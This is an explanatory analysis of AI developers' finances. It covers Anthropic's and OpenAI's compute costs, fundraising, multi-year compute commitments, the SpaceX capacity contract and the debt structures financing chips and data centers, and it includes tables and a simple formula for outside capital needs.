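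The study is good evidence against the claim that every frontier model already pays for itself. It doesn't show that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because the research may help later models and the customers may stay. It also covers only one company, in a period when margins were low. Anthropic's gross profit in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its R&D compute bill for all of 2025. That comparison leaves out the cost of research staff, and some of the profit came from models developed in 2026, but it suggests GPT-5's result was not typical of what came later.

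### What published accounts leave out

Anthropic's share prospectus has more detail than anything outsiders had for OpenAI, but they still can't use it to test a single model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports one combined expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of all its compute. The ratio reached 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) expresses it as 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025.

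This ratio combines serving costs with research, so it is neither m nor r. A ratio of 2.08 would mean a gross margin of 76% if half of the compute had gone to serving customers, and 88% if a quarter had. Cutting research would also raise the ratio, making Anthropic look more efficient while weakening its next model.

To calculate r for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, an outsider would need the revenue from that model alone. Anthropic must know this figure for customers who pay by the token, because each model has its own price. Subscription revenue is harder to divide by model, because one monthly fee covers several. An outsider would also need the cost of serving each model and the research spending behind it, and Anthropic publishes neither.

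Even Anthropic can't measure all of this exactly. Rao said that a variable cost for each extra customer doesn't really fit the business, because Anthropic may have decided on its compute a year earlier and uses the same chips for everything. The value of m therefore depends partly on an accounting choice about how much of an idle chip's cost to assign to serving customers.

A model's sales also don't show how much the company gained by developing it. Suppose customers pay $5 billion for a new model but would have paid $3 billion for the old one if the new one had never come out. The new model then added only $2 billion. If those customers would all have left for a rival instead, it added the full $5 billion. Accounts can't show which is true, because they record only what customers did.

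## How to judge whether adoption lowers the need for capital

Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, during the only one of its last seven quarters with an operating profit. Its revenue and the amount it was raising from investors were both higher than ever. Whether adoption lowers a company's need for capital depends partly on how quickly the company is growing and how far in advance it has to pay for chips.

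### The two arguments

The argument that adoption lowers the need for capital has four steps:

1. Training costs the same whether a model has few users or many.
2. Each new customer pays more than it costs to serve them.
3. As customers increase, gross profit grows and the training cost per customer shrinks.
4. Gross profit eventually covers training, and the company no longer needs investors.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in a January 2026 post that "revenue funds the next leap" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*, 2026). According to LongPort, chief executive Sam Altman said in a December 2025 podcast that OpenAI was losing money because it was expanding training so rapidly. He expected revenue to cover training costs eventually, as serving customers takes up a larger share of the company's compute.

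The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. Each new customer sends requests, and the developer needs chips to answer them.
2. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, as Dario Amodei told Patel.
3. The developer therefore has to commit to chips for future customers while only its current customers are paying.
4. The faster adoption grows, the larger the next bill is compared with current revenue, and investors have to cover the difference.

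Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training, and each customer pays $120 a year and costs $60 to serve. With 10 million customers, the company has $600 million left after serving costs, so it loses $400 million once it pays for training. With 100 million customers, it has $6 billion left and makes a profit of $5 billion, because the training cost per customer falls from $100 to $10.

But the company first needs chips to serve 90 million more customers, at a cost of $5.4 billion a year. If it rents them and pays a quarter of the first year's bill in advance, it needs $1.35 billion before those customers pay anything. Buying the chips takes much more money upfront. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion upfront, while Amodei puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $10 to $15 billion. An owner therefore pays roughly three years of costs at once, or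 about $16 billion in this case. In total, the company needs between $1.75 billion if it rents and $16.6 billion if it buys, compared with the $400 million it would have needed to stay small.

Both arguments are right about this company, but in different years. It can fund itself from its profits if it stops growing at 100 million customers. If it expects to grow tenfold again, the deposit on the next set of chips is $13.5 billion, and its $5 billion profit covers little more than a third of that.

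Developers have been raising their research spending every year, but the case for lower capital needs also assumes that training costs stay fixed. Adoption often means heavier use by the same customers. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports that existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier, and that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges. Heavier use requires more chips even if nobody new signs up. Usage-based charges rise with that use, whereas a subscriber on a flat fee can double their requests without paying more.

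### Altman's defense of spending ahead of revenue

In late 2025, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing, while its revenue was reported to be $13 billion a year. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a podcast how the company could afford this. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and growing steeply, according to Ma's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (2025). "We are taking a forward bet that it's going to continue to grow," he said. He expected the growth to come from ChatGPT, selling computing capacity to others, consumer devices and AI that automates science.

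A few days later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with a revenue run rate above $20 billion and to "grow to hundreds of billion by 2030", as quoted by ITPro. The $1.4 trillion would be spread over eight years. He said OpenAI couldn't wait for the revenue first because large computing projects take years to build and a shortage of compute was already forcing the company to limit usage and delay features. He called the risk of having too little compute "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", as CIOL (2025) reports. He added that OpenAI might raise more equity or debt, and that if the bet failed, the market, not the government, should deal with it.

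Altman therefore accepts that OpenAI has to buy chips before it earns revenue from them. He thinks customers will eventually cover the cost, but OpenAI needs outside capital until then.

The growth he needed was high but not absurd. Commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years average $175 billion a year. If revenue reached $300 billion, OpenAI would spend 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, the same as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. To grow from $20 billion to $300 billion in five years, revenue must rise about 72% a year. OpenAI's run rate was well ahead of that path at the end of September 2026, at roughly $50 billion. It then stayed there through November, nearly 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), a summary of reports by several newspapers.

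### Three measures that can disagree

**Compute expense in dollars** measures the size of the operation. **Compute expense per dollar of revenue** is the share of revenue spent on computing. **Outside capital raised per year** is the money that investors and lenders put in. A fast-growing company's compute expense can rise and its fundraising can reach a record while its compute expense per dollar of revenue falls, so people on both sides of the argument can find support in one of these measures.

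Anthropic's 2026 filings give enough information to track the first two quarter by quarter. The compute figures for the third quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from growth rates, ratios and totals that Anthropic disclosed.

| Anthropic | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
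| Compute expense | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue ÷ compute expense | 0.68 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Compute expense per dollar of revenue | $1.48 | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating result | loss | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |

Over the year, compute expense rose almost fivefold, but compute expense per dollar of revenue fell by more than half. Revenue went from about two thirds of compute expense to well above it.

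This improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when revenue grew 47% but compute expense grew 78%. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. It did not publish how much more the short-term compute cost than capacity under multi-year contracts. If it cost 50% more, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra. Without that extra cost, it would have had an operating profit of $1.1 billion and a ratio of 2.07, almost exactly the same as in the second quarter. The higher price of short-term compute could therefore account for the entire fall in the ratio, although Anthropic may also have used some short-term compute in the second quarter.

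Lower prices for customers had a smaller effect. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding that amount back to revenue would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78.

### The $104 billion loss that used almost no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, three times its revenue. That figure alone is not enough to judge how much of its investors' money the company used.

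Most of Anthropic's loss, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the note, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. The loss was large because Anthropic's valuation had risen so much. Mowshowitz points out that holders had in effect already converted the notes.

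The operating loss for the same nine months was $1.3 billion, which includes charges that use no cash, such as paying employees in shares. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Operating cash flow is the best of these figures for judging capital need, although it leaves out equipment purchases.

### What Anthropic raised, and what it used

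| Anthropic's equity funding in 2026 | Amount | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Series G, February | $30.0 billion | $380 billion |
| Series H, May | $65.0 billion | $965 billion |
| Public share sale, November | $91.6 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Private sale alongside it, November | $26.0 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Total | $212.6 billion | |

The public sale was much larger than planned. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company proposed to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 to $63 billion. A day later it set the price at $83, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It also sold about 300 million more shares than it had proposed, counting those the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) reported that seven companies, including Nvidia,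 Google and Microsoft, bought the $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale.

Anthropic's equity funding in 2026 was many times the $13 billion it raised in its largest round of 2025. If fourth-quarter revenue is about $20 billion, in line with Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate in October, the company will have raised about $4 from investors for every dollar of revenue in 2026.

Money raised isn't the same as money needed, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that adoption increases the need for capital. Mowshowitz calculated in October, before the share sale, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. A company may also raise more than it needs because its shares are expensive. The two November sales together brought in $117.6 billion for less than 8% of the company.

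The next year's bills are a better guide to how much capital Anthropic needs. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If this covers its whole compute bill, and revenue stays at $80 billion a year and other cash costs at the third-quarter rate of about $18 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $8 billion short. It had many times that amount before the share sale. With 12% more revenue, it would have no shortfall.

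The rest of the money is for later years and for protection against a fall in demand. By the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes in the next twelve months. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue.

### The same measures for OpenAI

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34.0 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. 杨's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026), a Chinese summary of the accounts, gives research and development as $19.2 billion of those costs. That is well above the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues used, so GPT-5 probably fell even further short of earning back its cost than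 they estimated.

OpenAI's net loss, like Anthropic's, is a poor measure of how much capital the company needs. Zitron puts the loss at $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts it at $60.4 billion. Both figures reflect a non-cash charge of $41.6 billion connected with OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
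| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | about $35 billion expected |
| Compute spending | about $7 billion | over $15 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| Compute spending per dollar of revenue | about $1.90 | at least $1.15 | about $1.40 |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $21.0 billion in Q2 and Q3 alone |

The 2026 losses are adjusted figures that exclude share-based pay, which makes 2026 look better in a comparison with 2025. Compute spending per dollar of revenue fell in 2025 and seems to have risen in 2026. But OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell during 2026, from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The total loss still rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because revenue grew by about half.

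OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It raised about $3.50 for every dollar of revenue it expected that year, close to Anthropic's $4, even though Anthropic's operations were producing cash and OpenAI's were using it up quickly. Current losses therefore explain only part of what these companies raise. Both were also preparing to buy far more compute than they already used.

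The companies differ in how easily each could raise more. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, lowered the valuation it was asking for, and still had trouble finding enough investors. OpenAI was in no immediate danger, since it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Adoption seems to affect the supply of capital as well as the need for it, since investors were eager to fund the company whose customers already covered its compute bill.

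Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's compute expense per dollar of revenue therefore looks somewhat lower than it would under OpenAI's method.

### The danger of buying too much

Amodei explained to Patel in February 2026 why he would not buy as much compute as possible. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached a run rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the run rate would be $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Because data centers take so long to arrange, Anthropic would have to decide in early 2026 whether to order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027.

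Amodei said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. It would be short by $200 billion in the first year, before paying employees. For comparison, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned up to $520 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, based on figures in Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026).

A 20% shortfall is a small error in a forecast of hundredfold growth. Revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the growth came a year late.

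The table compares this order with a smaller one of $300 billion a year, an amount Amodei also mentioned. It assumes that half of the compute goes to research and that each dollar of the rest can support $3 of revenue, as in Amodei's other example. The smaller order can then support at most $450 billion of revenue.

| Demand at the end of 2027, per year | Result with $1 trillion of compute | Result with $300 billion of compute |
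|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth each year) | zero | +$150 billion, with $550 billion of demand unmet |
| $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$150 billion, with $350 billion unmet |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth each year) | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| $100 billion (growth a year late) | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

In the fivefold case, revenue would pass $1 trillion one year later and the large order would be about right, but the company would need to borrow $750 billion in the meantime. Fast growth is therefore dangerous for a company that buys ahead. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, being one year late leaves the company with a tenth of the revenue it expected, compared with half if revenue is doubling.

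The example is extreme because the company plans to spend all of its expected revenue on compute, so any shortfall in revenue would cause a loss. Amodei described a healthy margin as "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little". Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, was 15% in the third quarter. With the same costs, its revenue could have been 15% lower before it made an adjusted loss.

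### The cost of buying too little

A developer that runs out of compute has to limit how much customers can use, make them wait, risk outages when too many requests arrive at once, or take chips away from research. Its accounts may look excellent at the time because it isn't paying for idle chips, but it will lose revenue later if customers who kept hitting limits move to a rival.

Anthropic's year was closer to this problem than to the one Amodei described. Sacra estimates that its run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Tenfold yearly growth, which Amodei had called too risky to plan for, would have taken it to only about $61 billion by then. Revenue grew faster than that, and the company had to rent compute at short notice.

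The short-term compute was expensive, but turning customers away might have cost more. Anthropic earned an average of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute, so without the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, it might have earned up to $8.6 billion less. The loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have cut research first. At a 50% premium, it paid about $1.7 billion extra to avoid choosing between cutting research and turning customers away.

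Contracts with short notice periods also protect AI companies if demand falls. InterCapital describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its computing clusters until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If demand fell, Anthropic could stop paying within three months, but SpaceX could also take the capacity back with the same notice.

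Whether to sign a long-term contract depends on how likely the company is to need the capacity. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 under a long-term contract and $1.50 at short notice, and the company will need it with probability p. Reserving it always costs $1, while waiting costs $1.50 × p on average, so reserving is cheaper if p is above two thirds. If the short-notice price is $2, the threshold falls to one half.

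The threshold falls much further if short-term compute might not be available at all. If the unit would bring in $3 of revenue, reserving it pays off on average whenever p is above one third. This helps to explain how Altman and Amodei could reach different conclusions. Altman described demand as very likely and spare capacity as hard to find, in which case it makes sense to reserve a lot. But the calculation leaves out bankruptcy, which was Amodei's main concern. A company can follow the averages if it can survive several wrong guesses, but it has to reserve less if a single one would bankrupt it.

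### When outside capital would fall

The amount a growing company needs from outside depends on how much it has left after its costs and how much it must pay ahead for extra compute:

outside capital per dollar of revenue = d × c × (G − 1) − s

Here c is compute expense per dollar of revenue, G is the yearly growth factor of the compute bill (G = 2 means the bill doubles every year), and s is the share of revenue left after all cash costs, including research. The variable d is how much the company pays in advance for each dollar it adds to its yearly compute bill. It is 0.25 for a renter who pays a quarter of each year's bill one year ahead, and about 3 for an owner, using the data center costs above. A negative result means the company has money left over. The formula assumes that revenue grows as fast as compute.

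The table uses Anthropic's third-quarter figures (c = 0.58 and s = 0.15) and a better case in which compute costs 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 33 cents.

| Yearly growth in compute | Renter, Q3 margins | Renter, better margins | Owner, Q3 margins | Owner, better margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | needs $0.29 | $0.03 left over | needs $5.07 | needs $3.27 |
| 2× | about zero | $0.23 left over | needs $1.59 | needs $0.87 |
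| 1.5× | $0.08 left over | $0.28 left over | needs $0.72 | needs $0.27 |
| 1.1× | $0.14 left over | $0.32 left over | needs $0.02 | $0.21 left over |

A company that rents its compute and has Anthropic's margins could therefore double every year without new investors. If it grew fourfold every year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's compute spending has grown recently, it would need 29 cents from investors for every dollar of revenue. It would also need 29 cents if it only doubled every year but had to pay the deposit two years ahead instead of one.

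Owning data centers affects the need for capital far more than better margins do. Anthropic is moving toward ownership with Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to be cheaper than short-term compute. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks the move will test how efficiently the company uses capital, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Compute expense per dollar of revenue could fall while the need for outside capital rises, especially if Anthropic pays for the sites itself instead of leasing them.

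The total capital a company needs can also keep rising after the need per dollar of revenue begins to fall. If revenue triples while the need drops from 29 to 15 cents per dollar, the company has to raise about 55% more than the year before. The total falls only if the need per dollar shrinks by a larger factor than revenue grows.

Slower growth lowers the need for capital only if the company expected it. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. That is about 2.3-fold growth a year, close to what a company that rents its chips could fund without raising capital. But a company that has already ordered chips for fourfold growth must still pay for them if growth slows, and it will have less revenue than it planned. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing after September, and its forecast of 2026 cash use rose from $25 billion in February to $45 billion.

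## How to read a funding commitment

On October 26, 2026, *Fortune* published two articles about how much Anthropic had promised to spend on computing. Forlini put the total at up to $567 billion, while Kahn put it at as much as $750 billion. Both used the same filing, but Anthropic had left the total blank, so they added up different sets of contracts. A week later, the company's amended prospectus gave a total of $895.4 billion, and by November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion.

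Five questions help to make sense of any such sum:

1. Is it an ambition, a signed contract, money raised or money spent?
2. How many years does it cover?
3. Who pays first, before any customer does?
4. Who can cancel, and how quickly?
5. Who bears the loss if the expected revenue doesn't arrive?

Suppose a company says it will invest $100 billion in data centers over ten years. It has signed contracts worth $40 billion, can cancel half of that amount with three months' notice, and has spent $2 billion so far. Someone worried about bankruptcy should look mainly at the $20 billion it can't cancel, a fifth of the announced total.

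### Stargate

OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. They said the new venture would immediately start investing $100 billion in data centers for OpenAI and aimed to invest $500 billion in total over four years.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote on X within hours that "they don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, where construction had already begun.

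The Information reported that week that SoftBank and OpenAI planned to contribute $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX a combined $7 billion. The total of $45 billion was 9% of the full commitment and less than half of the first $100 billion. The partners expected to borrow the rest or find other investors, and OpenAI, which was losing money, would have to raise its own share. Musk was right that the partners didn't have $500 billion, but developers rarely have all the cash for a four-year construction program at the start, so lenders' willingness to supply it mattered more.

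Over the next year, the developer Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion for the buildings at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle rents the buildings, buys the Nvidia chips for them, and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. Banks also arranged about $38 billion in loans for two more sites, in Texas and Wisconsin. The funding for all three sites comes to about a tenth of $500 billion, not counting what Oracle spends on chips.

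In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and said their plans had reached nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. The first Abilene buildings were running by then. The plans relied heavily on a contract for OpenAI to buy computing from Oracle, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. Oracle has to pay first, and it said in February 2026 that it planned to raise $45 to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will still owe its lenders and landlords.

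OpenAI also lowered its wider spending plans, which a company can do without breaking a contract. Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion over eight years in late 2025, but by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to CNBC. The second figure covers a shorter period, so the cut is smaller than it looks.

### Anthropic's $895 billion

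Most of Anthropic's total is in signed contracts, which makes it firmer than Stargate's $500 billion was. The breakdown in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) shows that the payments are uneven.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
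| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

The payments will be hardest to make from 2028 to 2030. If Anthropic still spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support annual payments of $116 billion. That revenue would be two and a half times its run rate in October 2026. The payments drop after 2030, probably because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of its contracts for those years.

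The later total of $900.9 billion hardly changes this. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030.

The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) give the terms of the largest contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
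|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | mid-2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | at 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

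A funding commitment can be a minimum ("at least") or a maximum ("up to"). Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion even if it leaves their chips idle, and it may pay more. The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, so Anthropic may pay far less.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, depends on unmet conditions or on contracts that one side can end. For example, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. Nearly all of this money falls due after September 2027, so it hardly affects next year's bills.

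The total also excludes $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, mostly for Google's chips from 2028 onward. The total is therefore more than Anthropic must pay but less than it plans to pay.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft pay first, using their own or borrowed money to build the capacity, because Anthropic's minimum payments start only as each block becomes available. After that, most of the risk moves to Anthropic, whose customers can usually leave at short notice. Anthropic warned in its filing that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*).

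In December 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, it should be able to pay for that compute in about nine cases out of ten. Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then. Its minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, and its leases that had not yet started grew more than sixfold, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Revenue also grew much faster than expected, so Anthropic may have kept to its rule, but outsiders can't check.

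### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's original contract for SpaceX capacity, at $1.25 billion a month, came to nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either party could end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Once the full fee applied, Anthropic was therefore only committed to about three months' payments at any time, or $3.75 billion, which was 8% of the three-year total.

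The two companies have since expanded the deal. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, in December 2026. Neither side can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. If the deal ended on those dates, Anthropic would owe at most about $25 billion from October 2026 through May 2027, which is eight months at the full rate.

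Ending their agreement would hurt both SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion, more than a third of its third-quarter revenue, from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX would have to find someone else to pay for the chips if Anthropic left, while Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity it usually arranges 12 to 18 months ahead if SpaceX ended the agreement.

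SpaceX may have a reason to do this, since it trains its own Grok models at the same sites. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 to $5 billion, but the contract was much smaller then. The move would be hardest in a shortage, when SpaceX might want the chips back and other suppliers would have none to spare.

### How $34.5 billion of debt buys Anthropic's chips

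The best-documented deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, the chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Epoch AI traced how it works:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU racks for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors on the strength of that lease. Companies like this, which exist for one transaction, are called special purpose vehicles.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027.
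4. AI XPV buys the racks and owns them.
5. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
6. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most of what the lenders are still owed.

The debt has three parts, called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first. *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese article by 董 based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports who bought the two safest tranches.

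| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | US Treasury rate + 1 point | yes | banks |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | yes | insurers and other institutions |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | – |

A unit of the investment firm Apollo also put in $0.8 billion of equity and owns AI XPV, so that unit would take losses before any lender.

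If the lease payments repaid all the debt over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, they would total about $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic may pay less, because the investors also count on the racks having some value when the lease ends.

Broadcom doesn't supply the $30 billion it guarantees. It pays only if selling the racks doesn't raise enough, and its maximum payment is reportedly $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it owed the whole $34.5 billion:

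| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

These are worst cases for the amount owed. The lenders release money gradually and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt, so the full sum may never be outstanding at once. The resale price is harder to judge, because Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI had collapsed, and used AI chips would then be cheap.

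### What the interest rates show

The B lenders have no promise from Broadcom, so they rely on Anthropic's credit and the resale value of the racks. Their loan is the strongest evidence in the deal that investors trust Anthropic to pay, but it makes up only 13% of the debt. The 5.75% rate on A2 mostly reflects trust in Broadcom.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference between the two rates, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt, as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth. The A2 lenders also get paid before the B lenders, and they would accept a lower rate for that alone.

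The rates give only a rough idea of how likely lenders think a default is. If a default would cost B lenders everything and A2 lenders nothing, an extra 2.75 points would compensate for a default risk of about 2.75% a year, or 13% over five years. If B lenders expected to get half their money back, the risk would be about 5.5% a year, or 25% over five years. Lenders also charge for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell, so their estimates were probably lower than these.

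The rates also can't show whether frontier AI is a good investment. A lender to AI XPV needs Anthropic to survive for about five years and earns nothing extra if Anthropic's value rises. The buyers of Anthropic's shares took a different risk, because they lose money if the company survives but grows less than expected.

### The $15.2 billion of data center debt

The chips also need buildings and power. At five sites, separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

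| Site | Capacity for computers | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

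Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to the project company, and the project company repays its lenders. Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent. At Lake Mariner, for example, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer.

Google's promise there takes effect only when each lease begins. If TeraWulf finishes a building late, the lenders must rely on TeraWulf's promise to fund completion. This may be one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than A2. Lake Mariner's lenders had to finance a building that didn't exist yet, while AI XPV's release money as finished racks arrive.

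### Where the capital need goes

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Landlords, lenders and suppliers are buying the equipment, which makes Anthropic's need for capital look small. The equipment costs just as much, and someone still has to fund it before customers pay to use it.

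Leasing helps because a pension fund or insurer can wait years for its money more easily than a young company can, and lenders can take the racks if the payments stop. But leasing also replaces a purchase with fixed payments. Anthropic would still owe rent in a bad year, when a company that had bought its chips with cash would have no payments to make on them.

Anthropic leases Broadcom's equipment for five years, but some of its agreements for power and data centers run for 20, and it pays whatever the fuel costs. It will probably have to fill those data centers with three or four more generations of chips, each needing its own financing.

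Hardware suppliers also provide some of the capital. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of possible financing for Anthropic from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of potential conflicts of interest. According to Zinner, the Broadcom loan is specifically for renting Broadcom's equipment. If Broadcom lends Anthropic $1 billion and gets it back as rent, it records a sale but has no more cash than before, and it relies on Anthropic eventually earning enough from customers to repay the loan.

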